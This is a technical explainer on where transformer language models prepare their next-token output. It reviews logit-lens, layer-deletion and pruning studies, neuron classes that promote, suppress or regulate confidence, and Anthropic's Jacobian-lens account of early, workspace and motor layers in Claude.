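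One sentence in the paper describes the KL divergence in the early and middle layers as low, which must be an error. This curve has to end at zero, so it could not decline steadily from the midpoint if it were already low there. The plots' scales also run up to 8 for GPT-2 and 10 for Pythia. The sentence may refer by mistake to the KL divergence that results from deleting a layer, which is low in the middle of the stack.

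The curves also change direction well before the depth at which correct answers appeared in the logit lens in Billa's models. The readout starts to narrow halfway through the layers, but at that point it may still favour the wrong word.

To test for residual sharpening, Lad and colleagues repeated each layer in blocks of five, so that layers 5-6-7 became 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating layers from the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the final output, and repeating layers about 80 to 90% of the way through also improved benchmark scores. They take this as a sign that late layers sharpen the prediction by removing obsolete features.

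A simpler explanation is that these layers write along output directions, and running them twice makes those writes a larger part of the final vector. Doubling the planet example's logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 cuts the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 without removing anything. The experiment suggests that late writes line up with W_U, which supports the format criterion, but it is weaker evidence about how those writes change the prediction. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames this stage "residual calibration", which no longer implies a narrower distribution.

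Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are loose. One layer may take part in several stages, the stages describe averages, and individual tokens may follow different paths. Averaging can also produce a stage that no token goes through. Suppose the KL divergence for three tokens stays at 6 and then drops straight to 0, after layer 12 for the first token, layer 18 for the second and layer 24 for the third. The average falls from 6 to 4, then to 2, then to 0, which looks like a gradual commitment starting at layer 12, although each token commits in a single step.

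### Is there a boundary at the midpoint?

The deletion results alone would not suggest four stages. Deleting a layer does great damage at the start, little in the middle and, in some models, more again at the end. This pattern shows no boundary at the midpoint, where, under the hypothesis, the model begins to turn features into predictions. Lad and colleagues describe the layers on both sides of the midpoint as robust. The evidence for a boundary there comes mainly from the logit lens and from counts of prediction neurons, both of which depend on W_U.

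The paper has two further measurements that don't use W_U. The first is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs that have similar vectors at one layer also have similar vectors at another. A score of 1 means the two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and scale. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, the layers fall into blocks with high scores inside each block. This fits a division into stages, but two layers can have similar vectors without doing similar things or being dispensable. When Garcia removed one layer from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 9.6% if the layer was chosen by CKA, but by only 2.5% if it was chosen by interchange.

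For the other measurement, Lad and colleagues used the swaps in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They compared the MLP write of a layer moved one place earlier with three others: its own write in the normal order, the write of the layer that usually runs in that position, and the write of its new neighbour. In the first half of the stack, the moved layer's write most resembled that of the layer that usually runs there. So in this region a block's write depends more on its position than on which block it is, as expected if successive layers continue the same work.

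That resemblance drops sharply about halfway through the layers. From there on, an MLP block writes much the same thing wherever in the network it runs, and its write is nearly perpendicular to those of its neighbours. This is the best evidence in the paper that something changes at the midpoint, because the measurement doesn't use a vocabulary decoder. It doesn't show that output preparation starts there, since specialised blocks could equally be adding separate pieces of content. The evidence from attention heads is also mixed, as their writes in the second half become more distinct in Pythia and more alike in GPT-2.

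### Which tasks suffer when many layers go

Researchers who want smaller, cheaper models have gone further and removed whole runs of layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven models with 32 to 80 layers. To choose which n layers to drop, they measured how far the vector turns between layer l and layer l+n:

d = (1/π) arccos(cosine of the angle between h_l and h_(l+n))

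They removed the block with the smallest d, then usually "healed" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on at most 328 million tokens of web text.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, accuracy barely changed as Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, until it fell abruptly to chance. This happened after they had removed 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. The smallest values of d were mostly among the deeper layers. Blocks that included the last layer usually had the largest or nearly the largest values, and Gromov and colleagues conclude that one should never drop that layer.

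Performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers from Llama-2-70B. They suggest that shallow layers hold knowledge while deep layers do more complicated computation, such as reasoning. They also considered whether the drop might come from small errors accumulating when a model writes many tokens, but performance on MMLU with written-out reasoning stayed robust, which counts against that explanation.

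Another possibility, which fits the idea of output preparation better, is that removing layers damages the fine detail of the output. To answer an MMLU question correctly, a model only has to score one letter above three others, and a roughly prepared output is enough for that. In the usual form of HellaSwag, the model has to assign the highest probability to one of four whole sentences, so the result depends on the probabilities of many ordinary words. The loss on web text depends on the whole next-token distribution, and it rose with every layer removed, even after healing. Damage to fine detail would explain the HellaSwag and web-text results without any loss of reasoning, but the collapse of GSM8K could come from either.

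Healing makes it harder to tell what the removed layers did. Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers without measuring d, keeping only the last one. Before healing, accuracy fell quickly to near chance. After healing, this simpler method did almost as well as choosing layers by d. They infer that fine-tuning repairs the join between the layers on either side of the cut and teaches the model nothing new. If so, the remaining layers can quickly learn to do whatever output preparation the missing ones did. Accuracy after healing therefore shows how well a network can adapt to losing those layers, but the original may have worked quite differently.

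*ShortGPT* (2024) similarly reports that about 90% of performance remains after about a quarter of the parameters are removed. Its measure of importance, Block Influence, is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output vectors, so a layer that hardly changes the vector's direction counts as unimportant. This can be misleading near the output. A layer that adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to an input of length 10 scores only 0.005, even if that addition determines the next word.

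Part of the redundancy in deep layers may come from idle attention heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that many heads in these layers put most of their attention on the token that marks the start of the text, and that removing those heads hardly affects performance. But *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues, who found that which layers look redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to score them.

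### Running the middle layers out of order

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it on unchanged. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama2-7B and changed how it ran a block of middle layers without changing its weights.

Replacing every middle layer with a copy of the centre layer did by far the most harm, even more than skipping the middle layers entirely. The middle layers must therefore do different things, even if their vectors look similar. Running them in parallel on the same input and averaging the results did less harm than skipping them. Running them in reverse order did less harm than that, and running them in random order did less still. The least harmful variant ran the layers in parallel and fed their averaged output back through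 them several times.

A layer can evidently contribute something useful even when its input comes from the wrong place in the stack. The sums for swapping explain why, at least for layers whose writes depend little on one another. Scores fell most on GSM8K and ARC, a set of science exam questions, which suggests that some reasoning depends on doing steps in the right order within a single pass. Sun and colleagues count HellaSwag among the "semantic" tasks, for which order matters less, whereas Gromov and colleagues use it to test reasoning. Neither classification comes from the experiments, so the claim that deep layers are for reasoning rests mostly on the results for GSM8K and ARC.

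Sun and colleagues also compared the vectors after each layer by cosine similarity. In the 40-layer Llama2-13B, the layers formed four or five groups: the first layer, the next three, a long and uniform middle, and the last one or two. If output preparation begins where the vectors stop resembling those of the middle layers, it begins only a layer or two from the end. This is far later than the midpoint that Lad and colleagues propose for prediction ensembling, but the two results need not conflict. Late layers could make small additions along output directions over many layers before the vector as a whole changes direction.

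### Repair by later layers

The change in a model's output after a layer is deleted includes the later layers' responses to its absence. If they compensate for the loss, an important layer can look redundant. Lad and colleagues mention this self-repair as one possible reason for the robustness they found.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar effect in normal operation. In five of seven major families of open models, neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's writes on nearly all tokens. The strength of the correction depends on what the previous layer wrote. They suggest that a layer may write several candidate features and the next layer may remove those that don't fit.

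Suppose one layer raises the logit of *red* by 1.0 and the next layer responds by lowering it by 0.6, for a net gain of 0.4. Deleting the first layer leaves the second with nothing to correct, so the second may write nothing. The logit then falls by only 0.4, even though the deleted layer had added 1.0. If the second layer did not adjust, it would still subtract 0.6, and the logit would fall by the full 1.0. A small drop after deletion can therefore mean either that the layer contributed little or that the next layer was cancelling most of a large contribution. Layers on either side of the midpoint could thus have low deletion scores and still do a lot of output preparation.

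Patrawala and colleagues also found that the correction is strongest on punctuation and numbers. This may partly explain why mathematics is so sensitive to missing layers, though they did not test that.

### What a sensitive last layer shows

Deleting only the last layer gives the same output as applying the logit lens to the vector that enters it, so the KL divergence is the same in both cases. The damage from this deletion therefore can't serve as evidence, independent of the lens, that late layers prepare the output.

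The result is also ambiguous in the same way as a poor lens readout. A model may do badly without its last layer because that layer selects the next token, or because it converts an already settled answer into the scale and coordinates that W_U is fitted to. Both count as output preparation in the broad sense, but the choice of word depends on the last layer only in the first case. Replacing the layer with a fixed linear map could distinguish the two. If this restored most of the predictions, the layer would mainly be doing conversion. The tuned lens contains such maps, and in the deletion results of Belrose and colleagues, removing the last layer did little harm even without one.

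Swapping the last two layers raises the same problem, because the second-to-last layer then makes the final update before W_U is applied. The GPT-2 models tolerate this swap, which suggests that their last two layers write in compatible coordinates, but it doesn't show how early those coordinates come into use.

### Effects on later tokens

Scoring a deletion only on the current prediction also leaves out a question that matters for the dedication criterion, namely whether the model uses the layer's work for anything else. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at this in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer, ran the rest of the model, and measured the relative change in what each later layer wrote:

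(size of the change in the later layer's write) / (size of its normal write)

For each pair of layers, the value kept is the largest over all tokens and prompts, to avoid missing computations that the model needs only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the stack changed the writes of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although these layers mattered just as much for the current prediction. In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping most second-half layers then had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. They conclude that the second half refines the distribution for the current token and doesn't compute results that later tokens reuse.

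This comes closer to testing dedication than any other deletion experiment, and it doesn't rely on a vocabulary decoder. The change also occurs at about the same depth as changes in several other measurements. Near the middle layers, the size of each layer's write relative to the residual stream drops, the writes go from tending to oppose the existing vector to tending to reinforce it, and the logit lens output starts to approach the final output. This evidence suggests that output preparation begins about halfway through the layers, as Lad and colleagues hypothesized.

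However, the evidence is narrower than the conclusion. Unless otherwise noted, the results come from ten GSM8K math problems. The drop in relative size may account for part of the weak effect on later layers, because removing a small write from a large vector barely changes the next layer's input. A near-zero effect on these problems also can't rule out other uses in other kinds of text, such as a long story in which a name matters again much later.

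Csordás and colleagues also tested individual tokens in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the vector at one token and one layer with an uninformative average, then measured how the probabilities of the answer changed. In an arithmetic question, replacing the vector at any token of the problem affected the answer until about the middle of the stack, but had little effect after that. By then, the information from the rest of the problem has apparently reached the answer position. Later layers could still be calculating the answer from that information, so even in this example the second half of the stack may do some content computation as well as output preparation.

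## Neurons that promote or suppress tokens in late layers

Studying single neurons gives a finer view than deleting a layer, which removes thousands of neurons and the layer's attention heads at once. Multiplying an MLP neuron's fixed output vector, w_out, by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses, without running the model on any text. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common in the second half of the model's layers, but neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber them near the end.

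### What each neuron adds to the logits

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, set out the arithmetic. Leaving the final normalisation aside, a neuron that activates with strength m changes the logit of token t by

m × (row of W_U for t) · w_out

The activation m depends on the text, but the rest is fixed once training ends.

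Geva and colleagues tested whether the tokens each neuron raises most form sensible groups. They had graduate students inspect the top 30 tokens for ten random neurons per layer in the 12-layer GPT-2 and in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. The students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens, such as the one linking *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea* and *sushi*. They could assign 37% of the top tokens to a pattern in GPT-2 and 55% in the Wikipedia model, compared with 16% and 23% for random vectors.

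The patterns appeared in every layer. If promoting a group of tokens counted as output preparation, that preparation would begin at layer 1. But Geva and colleagues take most of these neurons to represent general concepts rather than to favour one next token. A neuron in layer 8 that promotes *coffee* and *sushi* may only indicate that the passage is about food, in a direction that happens to lie near the unembedding rows for food words.

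One study examined whether a token reaches the top of the ranking because neurons raise it or because neurons lower its rivals. In a 24-layer GPT-2, it took the ten neurons with the largest writes in each layer and averaged their strongest effects for and against a token. These averages were +8.5 and −4.9 when a token took first place and kept it. When a token lost first place, they were +4.0 and −3.6, and the mean effect was close to zero. Tokens therefore seem to fall mostly because others rise past them. In the last two layers, however, some of the dominant neurons strongly suppressed the leading token.

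### Telling prediction neurons from suppression neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found that exception to be part of a general pattern. They studied five versions of GPT-2 medium that differ only in their random starting weights, each with 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. For every neuron, they compared w_out with each row of W_U, which gives one number per token, and looked at how those numbers were distributed.

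Three notable kinds of neuron promote or suppress tokens in late layers. A prediction neuron promotes a small, coherent set of tokens and has little effect on the rest. One promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. A suppression neuron instead suppresses a set of tokens, such as those containing an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons split the whole vocabulary, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing those that don't.

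Two statistics pick out the first two kinds automatically. If z_t is the neuron's effect on token t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these effects over the vocabulary, then

skew = average of ((z_t − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((z_t − μ) / σ)⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from all the others, because the fourth power makes large deviations dominate the average. Fourth powers are never negative, so kurtosis doesn't show whether those tokens are above or below the mean. Skew does, because cubing preserves the sign of each deviation. High kurtosis with positive skew marks a prediction neuron, and high kurtosis with negative skew marks a suppression neuron. For comparison, a normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

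The table applies the test to four invented neurons and a vocabulary of six tokens.

| Neuron | *red* | *blue* | *green* | *Mars* | *moon* | *the* | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.79 | 4.20 |
| Suppression | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | −1.79 | 4.20 |
| Partition | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
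| Unclassified | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1.67 | 0 | 2.04 |

In the first row, the mean is 0.5, so *red* is 2.5 above it and the other five tokens are 0.5 below. The variance is (6.25 + 5 × 0.25) / 6 = 1.25. The cubed deviations average 2.5, and dividing by σ³ = 1.40 gives a skew of 1.79. The fourth powers average 6.56, and dividing by σ⁴ = 1.56 gives a kurtosis of 4.20.

That is the highest kurtosis possible with six tokens. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a neuron that raised only one token would have a kurtosis of about 50,255. Multiplying a row by 0.001 would leave its skew and kurtosis unchanged, so the test shows whether a neuron promotes or suppresses tokens, but not how strongly it does so or how often it activates.

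In GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the halfway point, until the very end, where the pattern shifted suddenly to a much larger number of suppression neurons. The profile was nearly identical in all five GPT-2 medium models. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which might have produced the pattern artificially, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results.

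Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that activate on the same text in all five GPT-2 models. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model passed their threshold, but almost all of those in later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. They compare these neurons to motor neurons because both are easier to understand by what they do than by what they represent.

### Counts in 16 models

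Lad and colleagues used these neurons as evidence for the last two of their four stages. In their 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and are densest about 85% of the way through the layers. They become less dense over roughly the last tenth of the layers, where suppression neurons outnumber them.

The densities vary widely between model families. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. These figures are five to eight times those for GPT-2 and three to seven times those for Pythia. The older Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than later Phi models, and its logit-lens readout approaches the final output more slowly. In general, the readout approaches the output fastest in the layers where the density of prediction neurons is rising.

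This match is weaker support than it may seem because both measurements use W_U, and a layer with many neurons that write along the rows of W_U will tend to move the readout. The readout also keeps approaching the output over the last tenth of the layers, sometimes faster than before, even as prediction neurons become rarer.

The counts also depend on the kurtosis threshold. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, used a very high one for OLMo-7B, an excess kurtosis of about 231. They found 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons among 352,256, about 0.5% in total. Most were again in the final layers, so the threshold seems to affect the percentages more than the depths at which these neurons appear.

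Gerstner and Schütze point out a further problem with newer models, which mostly use gated neurons. A gated neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, passes one through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the other. If that other reading is negative, the neuron can subtract w_out instead of adding it, so a neuron whose w_out has positive skew would suppress the tokens it seems to promote. They guess the usual sign by checking whether a neuron's two reading vectors point the same way, but describe this guess as not very trustworthy. Skew alone therefore can't separate prediction from suppression in the five Llama and Qwen models that Lad and colleagues studied, which have gated neurons. The GPT-2 and Pythia results don't have this problem.

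Output preparation starts near the network's midpoint by the format criterion, because prediction neurons, which write specifically along a few rows of W_U, become common there. The dedication criterion requires more evidence, because a list of the tokens a neuron promotes doesn't show what else the model uses the neuron's output for.

### Testing whether the neurons work as a group

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that many prediction and suppression neurons often affect the same class of tokens. They suggest that these neurons form an ensemble, where each neuron's estimate is rough and has its own errors, but the sum is more reliable. Lad and colleagues tested this on words ending in "-ing".

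They gave GPT-2 XL passages of 24 tokens, half of which had a final token ending in "-ing". They trained linear classifiers on the activations one token earlier to predict whether the final token would have that ending. They first trained one classifier on each of 32 prediction and suppression neurons with large effects on "-ing" tokens, then ranked the neurons by accuracy and trained further classifiers on the best two, the best three and so on.

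The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model. This fits the ensemble idea, because the neurons evidently carry partly different information about the ending.

However, the comparison with the model favors the classifiers, which were trained to answer exactly this yes-or-no question, while the model was choosing among 50,257 tokens. A classifier with more inputs also usually beats one with fewer, whether or not the model combines those inputs in the same way. Switching off groups of neurons and measuring the change in the probability of "-ing" words would be a more direct test.

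The activation of a neuron that suppresses "-ing" words can be a strong sign that one is coming. Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that neurons that suppress years activate far more often when the next token is a year. They suspect that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain. If the neurons served to remove tokens that don't belong, they would presumably activate mainly when the next token was not a year.

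### Changing confidence without favouring a token

One last-layer neuron in GPT-2 medium has some of the largest weights in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varies less between tokens than that of any other neuron. This puzzled Gurnee and colleagues because training penalises large weights, so weights this large should do something useful.

Gurnee and colleagues describe an entropy neuron that works through the final normalisation. When they fixed its activation at high values, it lengthened the residual-stream vector, so the normalisation scaled the vector down more. This moved the logits closer together, which raised the entropy of the output but left the ranking of the tokens mostly unchanged.

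The three-token model from the logit-lens section shows how this works. Its rows of W_U were (3, 0) for *red*, (−2, 1) for *blue* and (0, 3) for *Mars*, and its final vector was (5, 0). Suppose the residual stream has a third dimension, in which every row of W_U has a zero. An entropy neuron adds 5 along this dimension, so the vector becomes (5, 0, 5), with length 7.07. Normalising to length 1 gives (0.71, 0, 0.71). The logits shrink from 3, −2 and 0 to 2.12, −1.41 and 0, the probability of *red* falls from 0.947 to 0.870, and the entropy rises from 0.23 to 0.45. Yet W_U w_out is zero for all three tokens, so the neuron has no direct effect on any logit.

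Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that real models have directions in the residual stream with hardly any effect on the logits. GPT-2 small has about a dozen of these among its 768 dimensions, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively into them.

To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron to its average activation and measured the change in loss twice, once with the normalisation responding as usual and once with its scaling factor held at the original value. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B.

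The most thoroughly studied of these neurons, in the last layer of GPT-2 small, lowers the model's confidence in its predictions. In one passage, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron activates and reduces the loss from the mistake. When the model is right, the neuron slightly increases the loss. It also lowers the model's confidence on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, which makes the model very confident the second time through. When they kept the neuron from exceeding its average activation from the first time through, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%.

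They also describe token frequency neurons, which adjust confidence by moving the model's output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Those frequencies would be the best prediction without any context. One such neuron in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves the output closer to them, which lowers the model's confidence. Surprisingly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

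Entropy neurons prepare the output in the strict sense, because only the output computation can use what they write in the last layer. However, they contain no trace of the coming token. They also don't meet the format criterion, since they write in directions that W_U maps close to zero.

### Do late layers mainly sharpen the prediction?

Lowering a token's logit can have quite different effects depending on the token, although the term "residual sharpening" implies that suppression neurons remove unlikely tokens and so raise the probability of the model's top choice. The table starts from the logits of 2, 1 and 0 used earlier for the planet prompt.

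| Change | Probability of *red* | *blue* | *Mars* | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| Lower *blue* by 2 | 0.844 | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.52 |
| Lower *red* by 1 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 1.02 |
| Lower *red* by 2 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.98 |

A neuron sharpens the output distribution when it suppresses the second most likely token, but makes the model less confident when it suppresses the most likely one. In the latter case, slightly stronger suppression changes the model's top prediction. The skew test can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the neuron's weights, and which token is most likely depends on the text.

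Lad and colleagues report that entropy generally falls near the end of the stack, so the late layers sharpen the next-token distribution on balance, but several findings suggest that some late neurons flatten it. Entropy neurons do so directly. The suppression neurons for years activate when a year is likely, which looks more like reducing confidence in a plausible prediction than removing implausible ones. In the last layers of both models that Geva and colleagues studied, dominant neurons lowered the leading token's score, and some of the most extreme writes came from neurons that promote rare tokens, much like the frequency neuron in Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open, saying that suppression neurons make the distribution sharper or better calibrated. Better calibration can require either more or less confidence, because a model is well calibrated when, for example,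 the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time.

A single neuron can both promote and suppress the same token. Gerstner and Schütze studied what they call depletion neurons, which detect a direction in the residual stream and write against it. They found these neurons mostly in the last few layers of the 12 gated models they examined, and suggest that the neurons may be responsible for residual sharpening. One such neuron in OLMo-7B suppresses *again* in places where the actual next word is often *meanwhile* or *instead*, as sharpening would require. But after a word like *once*, where *again* is a plausible continuation, the neuron activates weakly in the negative direction and promotes *again*.

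Suppression can also be unrelated to choosing the next word. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters that activate only on one token or a few closely related ones. The largest model has 5,351 of them. Over 80% of these neurons suppress the tokens that trigger them. For example, one activates on *weather*, promotes *patterns* and *conditions*, and suppresses *weather* itself.

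These token detectors are in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues interpret them as removing the identity of the current input to make room for a representation of what comes next. So finding a neuron that suppresses tokens doesn't by itself show that output preparation has begun, even if the concentration of suppression neurons in late layers needs a different explanation.

### When late layers work against the right answer

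*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* describes models whose late layers may change the answer when they count how often a letter occurs in a word. If these layers only refined a choice that the model had already made, they might change its confidence but should rarely change the answer. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

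In most layers, a linear classifier could still read the count with over 80% accuracy from the last token of the word, even when the model answered wrongly. In Qwen, accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information may not have reached that position.

The paper then applies the logit lens before and after each attention and MLP block, and measures

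gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

on about 100 wrong answers per model. In Qwen, the second-to-last MLP block widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads of the last layer by 9, and the last MLP block by 8. In Llama, nearly all of the effect came from the last MLP block, at about 7.5 points. The same pattern appeared in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

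The probability gap between the wrong and right answers doesn't by itself establish the paper's conclusion that late components suppress a correct answer the model has already worked out. The average covers only examples the model got wrong, so the gap must end up positive, and some layer has to widen it. Scaling up the logits could also widen the gap without changing which answer ranks higher. For example, if the wrong answer has a logit of 1 and the right one a logit of 0, the gap is 0.46, and doubling both logits raises it to 0.76. Showing that the late layers overrule a correct answer would require cases in which the correct count led before those layers and lost after them.

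Patching gives some further support. The researchers copied the activations of single heads from prompts where the model favoured the correct count into runs on altered prompts. One head in Qwen's last layer consistently moved the result away from the correct count, by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. So at least one late head seems to reduce the model's preference for the correct count, even when the model gets it right.

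Qwen's preference for 1 could also be a fallback. If the evidence about the count is weak when it reaches the answer position, the last layers may default to a common answer, much as a token frequency neuron shifts the output towards common words. Whether these layers overrule an answer or fill in for a missing one, they help determine the content of the answer as well as its wording. This is still output preparation, which includes selecting a token, but it means the answer can remain undecided until the last layer.

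### Neurons that the unembedding test misses

The classification starts from W_U, so it finds only neurons that act directly on a few tokens. It misses entropy neurons almost by definition. It also misses many neurons that promote several unrelated groups of tokens, because the effects on those groups combine into an unremarkable distribution.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) shows that the second group matters. The paper confirms that high kurtosis is a good sign of a neuron with one clear concept. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. But most neurons mix several concepts, so Avrahamy and colleagues rotate a neuron's weight vector towards nearby directions with higher kurtosis and collect those directions. Removing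 one of these directions from the neuron can stop it from promoting one concept and leave its other functions intact. A count of high-kurtosis neurons would miss these mixed functions, which could well be present before the midpoint.

The test also does not depend on the input. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that in models that run the same layers several times, the share of prediction and suppression neurons cannot change from one pass to the next, even if the layers' function does.

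Other neurons affect the output by controlling attention. In GPT-2 medium, a head usually writes very little when it attends only to the token that marks the start of the text. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that switches off a head in layer 5 by making it attend to that token. If the head would have brought in the word needed for the prediction, the neuron has a large effect on the prediction, but multiplying the neuron's output vector by W_U doesn't show which word that was.

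## Early, workspace and motor layers in Claude, read with the Jacobian lens

A small change to the residual stream at one layer can make some tokens more likely through its effects on later layers. Researchers at Anthropic built a vocabulary decoder, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, based on these effects and used it to divide Claude's layers into three regions.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes early, workspace and motor layers mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with depth rescaled to 0–100. The early layers, which the researchers also call sensory, are roughly the first third of the stack. The workspace layers run from about 38 to 92 and carry concepts that many later computations can use. The motor layers, above 92, drive the next token. If output preparation begins with the motor layers, it occupies less than a tenth of the stack. Lad and colleagues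 and Csordás and colleagues found signs of it from about the midpoint in other models.

The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In this theory, many specialised brain processes run in parallel and unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that broadcasts it to all of them. The researchers use the theory to predict how a model might store content that it can put to many uses, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

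### From a small change to a ranked list of words

Suppose that somebody changes the vector at layer l and position t by a small amount δ. The later layers carry the change upwards, and attention spreads it to later positions. To a first approximation, the final vector at position t′ changes by

(∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)) δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. The number in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes with entry j of the earlier vector.

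If we ignore other positions, each layer turns h into h + F(h), so its own Jacobian is I + F′, where I is the identity matrix. With layers numbered up to L − 1, the Jacobian from layer l to the top is the product

(I + F′_(L−1)) ⋯ (I + F′_(l+1)) (I + F′_l)

The closer l is to the top, the fewer factors there are, and the product approaches I.

A Jacobian from a single prompt depends on what that prompt does with the content, so the researchers average:

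J_l = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, from text similar to what the model saw in pretraining. A sequence of that length has 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t, and in only 128 of them are the two positions the same. Effects on later text therefore enter the average along with effects on the next token. The readout is

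lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

which is the logit lens with J_l inserted. Each token's row of W_U J_l is its J-lens vector, the direction at layer l that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary dated 6 July, stresses that an active pattern doesn't mean that Claude is about to say the word.

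The averaging is meant to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. The table gives invented effects of a small push along one middle-layer direction in three prompts about Mars.

| What the prompt asks for | Effect on *Mars* | Effect on *red* | Effect on *two* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planet's colour | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Its number of moons | 1 | 0 | 2 |
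| Its name | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A lens computed from the colour prompt alone would label this direction *red*. The averaged lens labels it *Mars*, because the direction promotes *Mars* somewhat in every prompt but promotes each of the other words only for one question. However, averaging can hide content. If a direction promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally strongly in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens misses the connection.

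The researchers report that their qualitative results held up under several variations, such as holding attention patterns fixed or counting only effects on the current position. A lens computed from as few as ten prompts worked well. The choice of final layer matters more for locating where output preparation starts. For Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian runs only to the second-to-last layer because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier.

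### Thinking of citrus fruit while copying a sentence

In one experiment, researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly", just before "edly". The copied sentence doesn't mention fruit, so the experiment comes close to the no-report designs of consciousness research.

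At intermediate layers, the readout included *fruit*, *thinking* and *imagery*. *Orange* ranked first over a range of layers, and *lemon* sometimes appeared near the top. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token, *edly*. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the readout went from *arithmetic* to *nine* to *seven* before also switching to the next token. Over many trials of this kind, the target concept almost never appeared without an instruction about it.

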